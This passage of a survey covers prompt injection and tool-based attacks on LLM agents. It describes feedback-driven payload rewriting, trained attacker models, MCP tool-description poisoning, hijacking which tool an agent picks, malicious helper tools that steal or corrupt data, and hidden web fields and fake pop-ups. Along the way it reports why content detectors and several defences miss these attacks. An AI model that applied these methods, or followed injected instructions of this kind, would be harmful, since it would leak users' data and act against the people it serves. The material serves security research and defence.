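Two systems from 2026 extend the approach of rewriting after feedback. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker's goal fixed and optimises the disguise around it. After each attempt, a rule-based program labels the result as a success, a partial success, detected or ignored, and adds an explanation. A language model then rewrites the payload using this feedback and the record of earlier attempts. The search starts from a collection of disguises based on submissions to a public attack contest, and adds new ones based on failed attempts.

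Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTools*, optimise both the wording and the choice of tool. Their objective is the probability that the agent's next action is a call to the attacker's chosen tool:

max P(aₜ₊₁ = f | τₜ, oₜ ⊕ p).

Here f is the chosen tool, τₜ is the run so far, and oₜ ⊕ p is a tool output with the payload p added. When an attempt fails, a language model examines the agent's reasoning to find out why, and the system revises its strategy. The system also predicts which tool the agent would normally call next and targets a harmful one with a similar purpose. During a coffee order, for example, it would target a payment rather than a file deletion, which would stand out.

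The table gives attack success rates without added defences. AgentVigil and AutoHijacker are earlier automated attacks.

| System and test set | Agent's model | Best fixed payload | Earlier automated attack | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterInject, AgentDojo | GLM-5.1 | 11.6% | 18.2% (AgentVigil) | 17.5% |
| IterInject, AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 23.1% (AgentVigil) | 26.5% |
| IterInject, AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9% | 39.2% (AgentVigil) | 47.8% |
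| IterInject, AgentDojo | Qwen3.5-27B | 26.3% | 29.0% (AgentVigil) | 32.4% |
| AdapTools, IPI-3K | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 12.0% (AutoHijacker) | 26.1% |
| AdapTools, IPI-3K | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.4% | 9.3% (AutoHijacker) | 20.3% |
| AdapTools, IPI-3K | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.2% | 22.4% (AutoHijacker) | 35.4% |
| AdapTools, IPI-3K | Qwen3-8B | 19.4% | 29.6% (AutoHijacker) | 60.6% |
| AdapTools, IPI-3K | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 37.6% (AutoHijacker) | 44.4% |
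| AdapTools, IPI-3K | Mistral 8B | 39.4% | 47.4% (AutoHijacker) | 69.3% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable. IPI-3K is Wang and colleagues' own test set, and an attack counts as a success when the agent calls the target tool. AgentDojo checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved, which usually also requires the right arguments. AutoHijacker's code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it, and their version may be weaker than the original. The models they tested are also older.

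Most of AdapTools' gain came from the wording. Without tool selection, it still reached 21.4% on GPT-4.1 and 52.7% on Qwen3-8B. Selecting the tool added 4.7 and 7.9 percentage points, respectively. Tool selection also assumes the attacker can see which tool the agent used last, as the operator of a server that the agent queries might.

IterInject had a modest advantage over AgentVigil on AgentDojo, but did slightly worse on GLM-5.1. It gained more on InjecAgent, a benchmark of harmful tool calls and data theft, where the fixed payloads almost never worked. IterInject's success rates there ranged from 33% to 90%, although AgentVigil again did slightly better on one model.

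A separate experiment on Qwen3.5-27B measured how much rewriting and a good starting disguise each contributed to attacks that aim for a harmful action. Rewriting alone raised the success rate from zero to 18.3%, a good starting disguise alone raised it to 24.2%, and the two together raised it to 66.7%. The feedback that guides rewriting is evidently much more useful when the search starts near something that works.

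Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully achieved five of nine goals, while a disguise written without feedback fully achieved one. They fully achieved none of the three goals that required lasting changes to files or memory. These results are weak evidence about the product in normal use, because they ran it with MiniMax-M2.1 instead of a Claude model and had the system approve every permission request automatically.

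Their study of Qwen3.5-27B's internal workings suggests why rewriting helps. In the model's middle-to-late layers, successful payloads received more attention than failed ones, and rewriting increased that attention. When the researchers blocked attention to the payload in those layers, 9 of 28 successful attacks stopped working. Blocking it in earlier layers stopped only 4, and in later layers only 3. A search that uses only the agent's responses can therefore influence an internal process it never observes. Most of the attacks still worked after the blocking, so attention in these layers is only part of the explanation.

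### Tests on newer models

GPT-5 is no longer a current model, and most newer studies use stronger searches than GCG and TAP. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that its feedback-driven rewriting succeeded 52.4% of the time against undefended agents, compared with 23.1% for the best of four earlier automated attacks using the same number of agent runs.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small language model to write payloads by rewarding it for each success. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. When they trained the attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded. They traced this to a lack of anything to learn from. The attacker writes K payloads for a case and learns by comparing those that worked with those that didn't. If each payload works with probability s, the chance of getting at least one of each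 is

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

For example, if s were hypothetically one in a thousand and K were 8, the attacker could learn from only about 0.8% of the groups, and if s were zero, the attacker could learn from none of them.

Yin and colleagues got around this by training the attacker on GPT-5-nano, then Luna, and then Terra. The attacker then succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. When they skipped Luna, the success rate against Terra was only 1.6%. A tester who had stopped after training directly on Luna and Terra would have seen a success rate of zero and might have concluded that both models were immune.

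The trained attacker also worked on six models it had not encountered in training. Within ten attempts it succeeded on 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.4% against a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. This is consistent with the poor transfer of GCG's text, because the attacker writes a new payload for each case and only its skill at writing them has to transfer. Someone attacking an application may therefore not need to query, or even identify, the model behind it.

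In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's own trained attacker had a much lower average success rate for indirect injection against GPT-5.6, below 4%, although it could query the model and refine its payloads. Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 18.3% of first attempts against Terra and 69.6% against Luna. The tasks, the amount of reasoning and possibly the model variants differed, so the rates can't be compared directly. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model's resistance to GPT-Red is weak evidence that it would resist a different attacker. Wallace and colleagues also found that payloads tailored to one model often failed on others.

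They also found that, in a test of direct prompt injection, an attacker that revised its text after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of attempts. Hofer and colleagues had suggested that fresh starts might be a better use of computing time than longer searches, because four independent attempts compromised many more task pairs than the average success rate implied. The two findings are compatible because each of those four attempts was a full search with its own feedback, not a single try.

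Claude Haiku 5.5 has also resisted most automated attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compared several automated attackers on AgentDojo. Against Qwen3.6-35B, with equal computing budgets, Yin and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 84.1% of task pairs and the best version of AutoPI on 68.2%. A fixed payload succeeded on 10.4%. Against Haiku 5.5, the fixed payload succeeded on 4 of 97 pairs, and the best attackers succeeded on only 6, with more than 500 attempts per pair.

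Haiku 5.5 may be much harder to hijack, but the attackers may also have been poorly suited to attacking it. Qwen3.6-35B wrote AutoPI's payloads for both targets, and Hofer and colleagues' results show how much the choice of payload writer matters. Yin and colleagues' attacker had not trained against Haiku. When they trained it further against another unfamiliar model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, its success rate within ten attempts rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. Damianakis and Psounis did not attack the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because hundreds of attempts per task would have cost too much.

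## How do attacks work through an agent's tools?

Tool-scoped attacks work through the tool itself, whereas most of the attacks described so far plant a payload in data that a legitimate tool returns. Developers often give agents tools written by strangers, any of whom could be an attacker.

### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The application running the agent connects to one or more MCP servers, which anyone can write and run. Each server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the application places them in the model's context. The server also carries out the agent's calls to those tools.

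An attacker who runs a server can therefore put text in the model's context before the user types anything, and the text stays there for every later decision. The security company Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning". *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) lists three forms that the company identified. The first is a hidden instruction in a tool's description. In the second, the "rug pull", a description changes after the user has approved the tool. In the third, tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool.

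*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests instructions hidden in tool descriptions, using 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. In each case, the agent has a server's ordinary tools plus one poisoned tool, and the user asks for something harmless, such as creating a file. The poisoned tool's description contains an instruction to do something harmful with one of the ordinary tools, such as reading the user's private login key. The attack counts as a success only if the agent calls the ordinary tool in the way the attacker wanted.

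The poisoned tool never has to run, because a familiar tool does the damage. A call to a familiar tool looks less suspicious, and since that tool already has the permissions it needs, the attacker also avoids any restrictions on new tools.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%. Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to the requests being ordinary ones, such as reading a file or sending an email. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the poisoned tool's description. In 18.9% of failures, the agent called the poisoned tool directly. The benchmark doesn't count this as a success, but it might still serve a real attacker because it runs the attacker's code.

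The most effective attacks changed a single value in a call that the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that added an unwanted call succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for what the poisoned tool appeared to offer, and 26.7% of the time when the tool was presented as a background check.

According to the study, more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Its evidence on reasoning is strong, since turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-8B raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%, and the rates for three larger Qwen3 models rose too. The evidence on size is weaker because, with reasoning on, Qwen3-14B was harder to attack than the smaller Qwen3-8B, and the fairly small Phi-4 was among the easiest targets, with a 70.2% success rate.

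Adding well-known override phrases to the descriptions raised the average success rate by only 2.0 or 2.6 percentage points, depending on the phrase. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one phrase reduced the success of value-changing attacks from 47.7% to 6.4%, while the other raised it to 53.7%. An attacker can therefore omit these phrases with little loss in average success, which leaves less for a filter to detect.

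These tests used fixed payloads and recorded only the agent's response to a single request. *SEAL* (2026) criticises most tool-poisoning studies for testing only one round, although real tasks take many. The models in these tests are also old now.

Reading a tool's description before approving it gives limited protection. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that an MCP server can change its description after the agent has approved it. Agent frameworks outside MCP allow something similar. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes toolkits that fetch their tools' names and descriptions from a remote server when they start. Honest developers do this to save work, but it also means that someone who reviews a malicious toolkit's published code may find only a harmless general description.

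The attacker may also take over a tool that was legitimate when the developer installed it. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* (AML.T0110), in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, describes this as a way to keep long-term influence over an agent. The attacker can change the tool's description or parameters, add hidden logic, or redirect its output.

### The same text in a description and in a tool's output

Wang, Gao and colleagues also took payloads from InjecAgent, where they appear in tool outputs, and put them in tool descriptions. The payloads succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8B with reasoning and never without it. The researchers suggest that a tool output stands out as the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one among many. They also point out that the InjecAgent payloads stated an action without saying when to take it. But they compared these payloads with differently worded ones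 that were also in descriptions, so the test doesn't show how much the location or the wording contributed to the low success rate.

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues isolated the effect of where an attacker's text appears. They added an attacker-controlled tool to AgentDojo and put identical text at the end of either its description or its output, keeping the user's task, the attacker's goal, the other tools and the scoring the same. They ran 6,830 attempts on 13 models across AgentDojo's four suites.

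They then asked whether the choice of location changes which of two models looks safer. Let r_out(a) be model a's average attack success rate over the four suites with the payload in the output, and r_desc(a) the rate with the payload in the description. Models a and b swap order if

sign(r_out(a) − r_out(b)) ≠ sign(r_desc(a) − r_desc(b)).

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) swapped order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half. So for this payload, knowing which of two models better resists malicious outputs gives little idea of which better resists malicious descriptions. Within single suites, the share ranged from 38.5% in Travel to 57.7% in Workspace.

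| Model | Attack success, payload in tool output | Attack success, payload in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| Mistral Large | 61.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

Averaged over all 13 models, attacks succeeded more often through tool outputs (37.5%) than through tool descriptions (31.5%). Testing only one route can miss a model's weakness to the other. All 403 attempts to attack GPT-5.4 through tool outputs failed, so a benchmark that used only outputs would have given it a perfect score.

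To measure how much an output-only test misses, Sakib and colleagues took the higher of the two rates for each model in each suite. This raised the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points over outputs alone. Most of the increase came from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Without them it was 2.1 points, and the median model's rate rose by only 1.4. An output-only test is therefore roughly right for most of these models but badly wrong for a few, and testers can't tell which ones from its results.

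A tester can partly predict which of the two locations is riskier for a model from its results on other suites. The location that was riskier across three suites was also riskier in the fourth in 76.9% of cases. Results from other model families did not help. Trying a few tasks in both locations first takes less testing. With five such trials, testers recovered about 73% of what they would have gained by testing both locations in full.

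The main experiment used a single payload template, filled in with different goals, and the paper doesn't claim that the rankings would hold for other wordings. The template presents the attacker's action as a requirement for using the tool, which may suit a description better than an output. An agent always has the tool's description in context but has to call the tool to read its output, so some of the low rates for outputs could come from agents that never called the tool.

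Follow-up tests varied the template on models that were vulnerable through descriptions. The full template succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing any one of its four supporting parts did not lower that rate, and the instruction alone still succeeded 21.7% of the time. One of those parts specified when to act, so these results count against the explanation that InjecAgent's payloads failed in descriptions because they lacked a trigger.

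A small replication outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs on four models, again found Gemini-3-Flash more vulnerable to attacks through descriptions and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to attacks through outputs. Llama-3.3-70B had been much more vulnerable through outputs in the main experiment, but in the replication, attacks on it succeeded 75% of the time through descriptions and 25% through outputs. Which route works better evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

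The software around the model seems to matter less than the model itself. *Weighing the Envelope* cites measurements that differed significantly between models but not between agent frameworks. A developer who replaces the model inside an existing agent would need to repeat the security tests.

### Getting a malicious tool chosen

A hidden instruction in a tool's description works as long as the description is in the agent's context. But an attacker who wants to run code or receive data usually needs the agent to call the malicious tool, and the agent may have many legitimate tools that do the same job.

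Agents with large tool libraries can't read every description for every request. Shi and colleagues describe the usual solution, which has two steps. A retriever converts the user's request q and each tool document d in the library D into lists of numbers, and keeps the k documents most similar to the request:

D_k = Top-k of Sim(f_q(q), f_d(d)), over all d in D.

A language model E then reads those k documents and picks one tool, E(q, D_k) = d*. A malicious document has to succeed at both steps.

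The attack that Shi and colleagues built, ToolHijacker, assumes an attacker who can't see or query any of the target's parts and doesn't know how users will phrase their requests. The attacker builds an imitation of the whole system from available models and invented tools, much as the attackers of PDF malware detectors trained a stand-in. With primes marking the imitation's parts, the attacker looks for the document d_t that wins most often over m′ invented requests:

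max (1/m′) Σᵢ I[E′(qᵢ, Top-k′(qᵢ; D′ ∪ {d_t})) = d_t].

The variable I is 1 when the imitation picks the malicious tool and 0 otherwise. The researchers split the description into two parts and optimised each for one step. One version of the attack uses gradients to optimise the selection part, and the other has a language model rewrite it after each round, as in TAP.

The experiments covered 14 tasks, each phrased in 100 ways, and eight models. One tool library held 199 legitimate tools and the other 9,650. When the larger library contained a single malicious document, the retriever ranked that document in the top five for at least 95% of requests. GPT-4o chose the rewritten version's tool for 96.4% of requests with the small library and 85.1% with the large one. The lowest rate for any combination of model, library and version was 70%.

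The attack needed both parts of the description. In a test on one task, a document with only the retrieval part always reached the top five, but GPT-4o selected it only 5% of the time. Hand-written injections were often not retrieved, which is the main reason even the best of them succeeded on only about 32% of requests with the small library. Chang and colleagues had found that retrieval was also a barrier for malicious documents in search systems.

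These rates measure how often the model chose the tool, not how often harm followed. The prompt also required the model to choose exactly one tool, which made declining difficult. The attacker also has to get the tool into the library. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because developers import tools in bundles and some repositories accept tools without review.

An attacker may not need a specially optimised tool description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) reports that a plausible tool name, with no malicious text in the description, drew calls to the malicious tool in 39% of runs on average. The paper's main attack, which did use the description, averaged 59%. With the name alone, the rate ranged from 12% to 55% across the three models.

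Promotional claims in a tool's description can also influence whether a model chooses it. Li and colleagues offered Qwen2.5 an ordinary Google search tool and a malicious one that they described as optimised for quick answers. Qwen2.5 chose the malicious tool for all 30 queries. Llama 3.1 was less affected by such claims and tended to call whichever tool came first in the list.

### Inserting a tool between honest ones

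A malicious tool can also work alongside a legitimate one instead of replacing it. Li and colleagues call this cross-tool harvesting and polluting. The attacker describes the malicious tool as a helper that prepares another tool's input or checks its output, so the agent calls it just before or just after the legitimate tool.

One of their examples involves a YouTube search tool that takes a comma-separated list as input. The malicious helper is presented as a way to build this list, so the agent calls it first. The helper builds the list, but if the search concerns a certain political candidate, it replaces the terms with ones about a scandal. The legitimate YouTube tool then returns real results for a search the user never asked for.

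An agent may call a tool even when it doesn't need one. For example, a financial news tool needs a company's stock symbol. GPT-4o-mini could generally supply the symbol without looking it up, but the agent still used a lookup tool when one was available. Agents of this kind tend to use external information over what the model learned in training, which is usually sensible because the model's training data may be out of date.

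Li and colleagues define the hijacking in terms of the agent's choices. Let T* be the set of tools that the agent would most probably choose in context S. The malicious tool t succeeds if

Pr(T* ∪ {t} | S) ≥ Pr(T* | S) + ε, with ε > 0.

The agent is more likely to choose the usual tools plus the malicious one than the usual tools alone. The malicious tool's output must also fit the task so that the run looks normal.

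Once in the sequence, the malicious tool can pollute data by changing what goes into or comes out of the honest tool, and it can harvest data through its own parameters. In one demonstration, a travel agent had to find the nearest airport to a place the user had named. The malicious tool's stated function was to check the location, and it had a parameter for the user's current address. The agent filled in the address if it knew it, so the tool could collect the address without being able to read the agent's context.

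The researchers automated the attack and ran it on real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. They could set up 66 of the 281 tools they had collected. For each tool, their program wrote one malicious helper to run before the tool and another to run after it, then tried each helper on five different requests. If a helper did poorly, the program improved the helper's description.

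| Result | Tools affected, of 66 |
|---|---|
| Agent called the malicious helper next to the honest tool | 50 |
| Helper obtained data from the task | 48 |
| Helper corrupted the tool's input or output | 45 |

A tool counts as affected if the attack worked at least once in five tries, so these figures are not success rates per attempt. Among the LangChain tools that could be hijacked, the median per-attempt rate was 100% for helpers that ran before the tool and 60% for those that ran after it. In one run, a helper changed Netflix's stock symbol to Nike's, which could lead a trading agent to buy the wrong shares.

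As with hidden instructions, weaker models were harder to exploit. Helpers written for the main test ran before the legitimate tool 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 25.9% with the smaller Llama 4 Scout. The rate was lower for Llama 4 Scout because it often got the order of the tools wrong, rather than because it resisted the attack.

Isolating an agent's tools from each other doesn't necessarily prevent attacks. IsolateGPT, an agent design that does this, still uses the tools' descriptions to plan, and in each of ten runs it placed a malicious fare calculator right after a real ride-hailing tool. It asks the user before giving one tool's data to another, but the request looks reasonable when the second tool is supposed to add tax and a tip to the fare.

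### Calling the right tool with the wrong values

In parameter poisoning, the agent calls the tool the user wanted but with a value the attacker supplied, such as an account number. The value can come from a poisoned tool description, as in MCPTox, or from ordinary content such as a review or a transaction note. Attacks through ordinary content overlap with environment-scoped attacks, because the attacker doesn't modify the tool.

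In *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 144 test cases on top of AgentDojo. The agent performs each task once in a clean environment and once with the attacker's content present. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out a tool call containing the attacker's value. Without defences, it succeeded in 93.1% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% with GPT-4o.

The table compares some of the defences they tested. The last column gives the share of tasks completed with no attack present.

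| Defence | Method | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Utility, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.1% | 57.6% | 90.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text for the model | 69.4% | 59.7% | 92.4% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with the user's request masked and compares tool calls | 79.2% | 43.1% | 86.8% |
| DRIFT | Checks each call against planned steps and limits on values | 39.6% | 37.5% | 86.1% |
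| CaMeL | Takes the permitted flow of data from the user's request | 0.7% | 2.1% | 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | Checks which source determined each value | 9.0% | 5.6% | 82.6% |

MELON looks for tool calls that the planted content causes by itself, so it can miss a false account number, which only changes a call that the user wanted. CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but with it the agent completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks.

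The same text can be legitimate evidence for one task and an attack in another, so a defender can't forbid all outside content from setting the values in a tool call. A banking assistant asked to pay a bill needs the account number on the bill. If the user asks it to pay a saved contact instead, the same number in a transaction note should not affect the payment.

AuthorityFlow, the researchers' own defence, works from this distinction. It uses the user's request to decide which sources may determine which facts, and fixes those rules before it examines the proposed call. It then traces each value back through the facts it depends on. A fact f with evidence E passes only if

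V(f) = S(E, f) ∧ Auth(E, f).

One defense checks whether the evidence supports a fact and whether the source of that evidence has the authority to settle the fact for the task. On Qwen3.6-27B, removing the authority check raised the attack success rate from 9.0% to 62.5%, and removing the support check raised it to 28.5%.

AuthorityFlow blocks bad values but doesn't supply the right ones, so under attack the agent completed only 27.1% of the users' tasks. Adding a step that repaired the call increased this to 58.3%. The researchers built both the defence and the test set, and they leave robustness to more complex adversarial reasoning to future work. The 9.0% figure therefore doesn't measure how well AuthorityFlow would do against an attacker who had studied it.

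### Providers that steer the agent

The attacker may be a business that wants the user as a customer. Some personal agents offer recommendations and follow-up help without a specific request. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied whether the provider of one option can get such an agent to promote that option to the user.

In their threat model, the provider can write only the content attached to its own product or service. It can't see the user's data, change the facts about any option or give the agent new permissions. It adds general directions for the agent to do up to three things: keep its attention on the provider's option, connect that option to what it knows about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The provider doesn't know why a particular user might want its product, but the agent can often work that out from the user's notes and history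 without sending that data to the provider.

The test had 144 combinations of task, user profile and difficulty, each with three options. GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models took turns simulating the user. The attack succeeded only if the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option.

| Test environment | Chose the provider's option, neutral content | Chose the provider's option, full attack | Gain in percentage points |
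|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% | 77.4 |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% | 47.0 |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% | 33.7 |

The three environments give the assistant access to user information in different ways, which may explain some of the spread. ProPerSim already supplies relevant memories of the user, so directions to use them add less.

Of the attack's three elements, personalisation raised the provider's success rate most. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, the simulated users chose the provider's option 11.8% of the time with neutral content and 43.8% when the directions only kept attention on it. Adding the personal connection raised this to 79.9%. Adding offers of help without the personal connection lowered the rate from 43.8% to 34.0%, although all three elements together reached 88.2%. The full attack also raised how often users chose any of the three options at all, from 36%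 with neutral content to about 90%, so the provider's gain did not come only from competitors.

To check whether longer sales pitches explained the result, the researchers showed 43 pairs of saved proposals to simulated users again. Users accepted 55.8% of the proposals without directed personalisation, and 60.5% after the researchers had made them about twice as long. Users accepted 90.7% of the personalised proposals, which were shorter than both other versions. They rejected every proposal that described a configuration they didn't need.

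A smaller test in PARE allowed up to five exchanges on 25 tasks, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. The assistant actively supported the provider's goal in 92% of attacked conversations and 32% of clean ones. The user fully approved 6 of the 25 tasks in attacked conversations, up from 2 in clean ones.

Simulated users may give in more easily than people do, so these figures don't estimate how many real customers a provider would gain. The provider's option always met the user's core requirements, and it was chosen less often when it was worse than its rivals. The experiments therefore show that a provider can influence a choice between workable options, which is what most advertisers want.

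### Why content detectors miss these attacks

A detector can only check the text it receives, and many agents run it only on tool outputs. Li and colleagues added such a detector to their test agent and attacked ten of the vulnerable tools again. The agent called helpers before the legitimate tool 76.9% of the time with the detector and 77.8% without it. The detector never received the descriptions that had led the agent to call the helpers.

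Other defences for tool outputs have the same gap. Sakib and colleagues tested three of AgentDojo's defences with the same payload, using three models on the Banking suite.

| Defence | Attack success, tool output | Attack success, tool description | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
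| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request after each tool output nearly halved the number of successful attacks through tool outputs but didn't reduce those through tool descriptions. The tool filter, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need, stopped every attack through either route. But it removed some tools that the agent did need, and the agent failed more than half of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

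The filter did much worse against Li and colleagues' helper tools, which still ran before the legitimate tool 67.4% of the time. A helper that prepares input for a necessary tool looks necessary too. The zeros in the table therefore apply to a malicious tool with no obvious use in the task, and an attacker can make a tool look useful.

Running the detector on tool descriptions as well would catch some hidden instructions, but it would also produce false alarms because honest developers write forcefully too. Li and colleagues found popular tools whose descriptions include an instruction that the agent must always use them in certain situations.

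ToolHijacker's malicious tool descriptions contain no stray commands. Shi and colleagues tested detectors on 14 malicious documents from each of the attack's two versions. One detector tells a model to repeat a secret phrase while ignoring the document, and flags the document if the phrase is missing. It missed all 28. Another, which looks for short stretches of improbable text, missed 13 of the 14 documents rewritten by a language model and 9 of the 14 produced using gradients. The samples are small, but the detectors fairly clearly missed these documents because they read like ordinary tool descriptions.

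Training the model to ignore instructions in data didn't help either. Two models trained this way, StruQ and SecAlign, chose the rewritten documents in 99.7% and 96.7% of selections from the small library. The model has to compare descriptions to choose a tool, so a persuasive description influences it without containing any instruction it could ignore.

In other cases the harmful part is in the tool's code rather than in the text. *MalTool* (2026) studies this kind of attack, which it calls largely unexplored. A tool can have an accurate description and return the correct answer while its code copies the user's data elsewhere. The attacker can also keep the malicious code on a remote server, where inspecting the tool won't reveal it. The defender has to limit what such a tool can access.

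## How do attacks work through the environment an agent reads?

Environment-scoped attacks leave the tools intact, so the attacker doesn't need the developer to install anything malicious. On many websites, anyone with an ordinary account can post a comment or review that an agent may later read.

These attacks use four main mechanisms. An attacker can hide text where software reads it but people don't see it, imitate parts of an interface, supply false facts without any visible command, or plant content that the agent saves and uses in a later session. One attack may combine several of these.

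### The AI Agent Traps classification

*AI Agent Traps*, by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives a broader classification, with six categories of malicious content based on what the content targets.

| Class | Target | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in parts of a page that people can't see | Experiments |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording with no command | Experiments on bias in language models |
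| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection that the agent searches | Experiments on poisoned retrieval systems |
| Behavioural control | Action | Instructions to find private data and send it out | Experiments |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | A signal that sends many similar agents after the same scarce resource | Mostly argument |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing the agent | Agent output that exploits the overseer's cognitive biases | Mostly argument |

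Franklin and colleagues call the last two classes "more theoretical" and expect such attacks to emerge as agents become more numerous. But The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. Both statements can be true, since a proof of concept may show only that an attack works once under convenient conditions, which would be weak evidence about large populations of agents or real overseers.

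### Text that software reads and people don't see

A browser draws a web page from its source code, and a person sees the resulting picture. Some agents get the same picture as a screenshot. Others get the source code or the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. Both can contain text that isn't visible in the picture, such as developers' comments, labels for blind users, and words in the same colour as their background.

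Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Verma and Yadav added hidden instructions to 280 static web pages. The instructions changed language models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. They also cite Keuper, who showed that authors can hide instructions to AI peer reviewers in white or tiny text in a manuscript, and that this significantly increased recommendations to accept. Zychlinski has described how a website can detect that a visitor is an agent and serve it a different page, so a person who checks the same address would find nothing wrong.

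Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *EIA*, used hidden page elements to steal personal information. EIA stands for environmental injection attack. The target was SeeAct, a web agent that chooses each action in two stages:

description = π₁(i, T, A)

action = π₂(i, h, description, T, A).

Here i is the screenshot, h is the source code, T is the user's task, and A is the list of earlier actions. In stage π₁, the model uses the screenshot to describe the next step, such as typing the recipient's name into the name field. In stage π₂, it uses the source code to find that field.

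The attacker adds an invisible field to the page, with a short note presenting it as the right place for the name. This changes the page's HTML but leaves the screenshot almost the same, so the agent plans the right step but then types the name into the wrong field. A script sends the name to the attacker and removes the field, and the agent carries on with its task.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 177 steps involving personal information, using saved copies of real websites. The best version of the attack placed a copy of the real field just above the original, and it succeeded on 70% of steps when the agent used GPT-4V. When they put the copy at the very bottom of the page's structure, it succeeded on only 4%. The weakest of the three models leaked information on at most 16% of steps, but it also completed only 10% of steps correctly without an attack, compared with 78% for GPT-4V.

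They also tried to steal the user's entire request, which might include travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. This never worked with an invisible field, because the model decides what to type by looking at the screenshot. When they made the text faintly visible, the attack succeeded on up to 16% of steps with GPT-4V, but never with the other two models.

The attacker in these tests controls the page's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a compromised software library. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, object that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect customers' card details without hijacking an agent. Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary web attacks can capture what users type into a page, but reply that users never type the full request there. This is a fair reply, but it makes the 16% result better evidence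 of a new risk than the 70% result.

Hidden text is also hard to screen out. VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, flagged none of the altered pages because the added text was ordinary language. Removing every invisible element would break legitimate pages, many of which hide elements until an animation reveals them.

### Misleading interface elements

An agent that works only from screenshots can't read hidden text, but an attacker can show it a fake button, advertisement or pop-up. People learn to dismiss most pop-ups, but an agent has to judge from the picture whether a box belongs to the application, and a dialog box seems to require an answer before the task can continue. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats this kind of deception as social engineering, which usually means manipulating people into compromising their own security.

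*Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fake dialogs on simulated Android phones. Android isolates apps from one another, so an attacker generally can't insert invisible elements into another company's app. But the attacker can distribute an altered copy of a popular app, such as an unofficial ad-free version, and display any dialog inside it.

Researchers tested three agents against fake dialogs on 39 tasks. One agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and another paired it with a smaller model that locates items on the screen. The third used GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small model that can run on a phone. Dialogs with fixed wording from an earlier benchmark worked 2.6%, 5.1% and 27.4% of the time, respectively. When an automated attacker could revise the dialog over up to 15 live attempts, the success rates rose to 88.9%, 95.7% and 92.3%.

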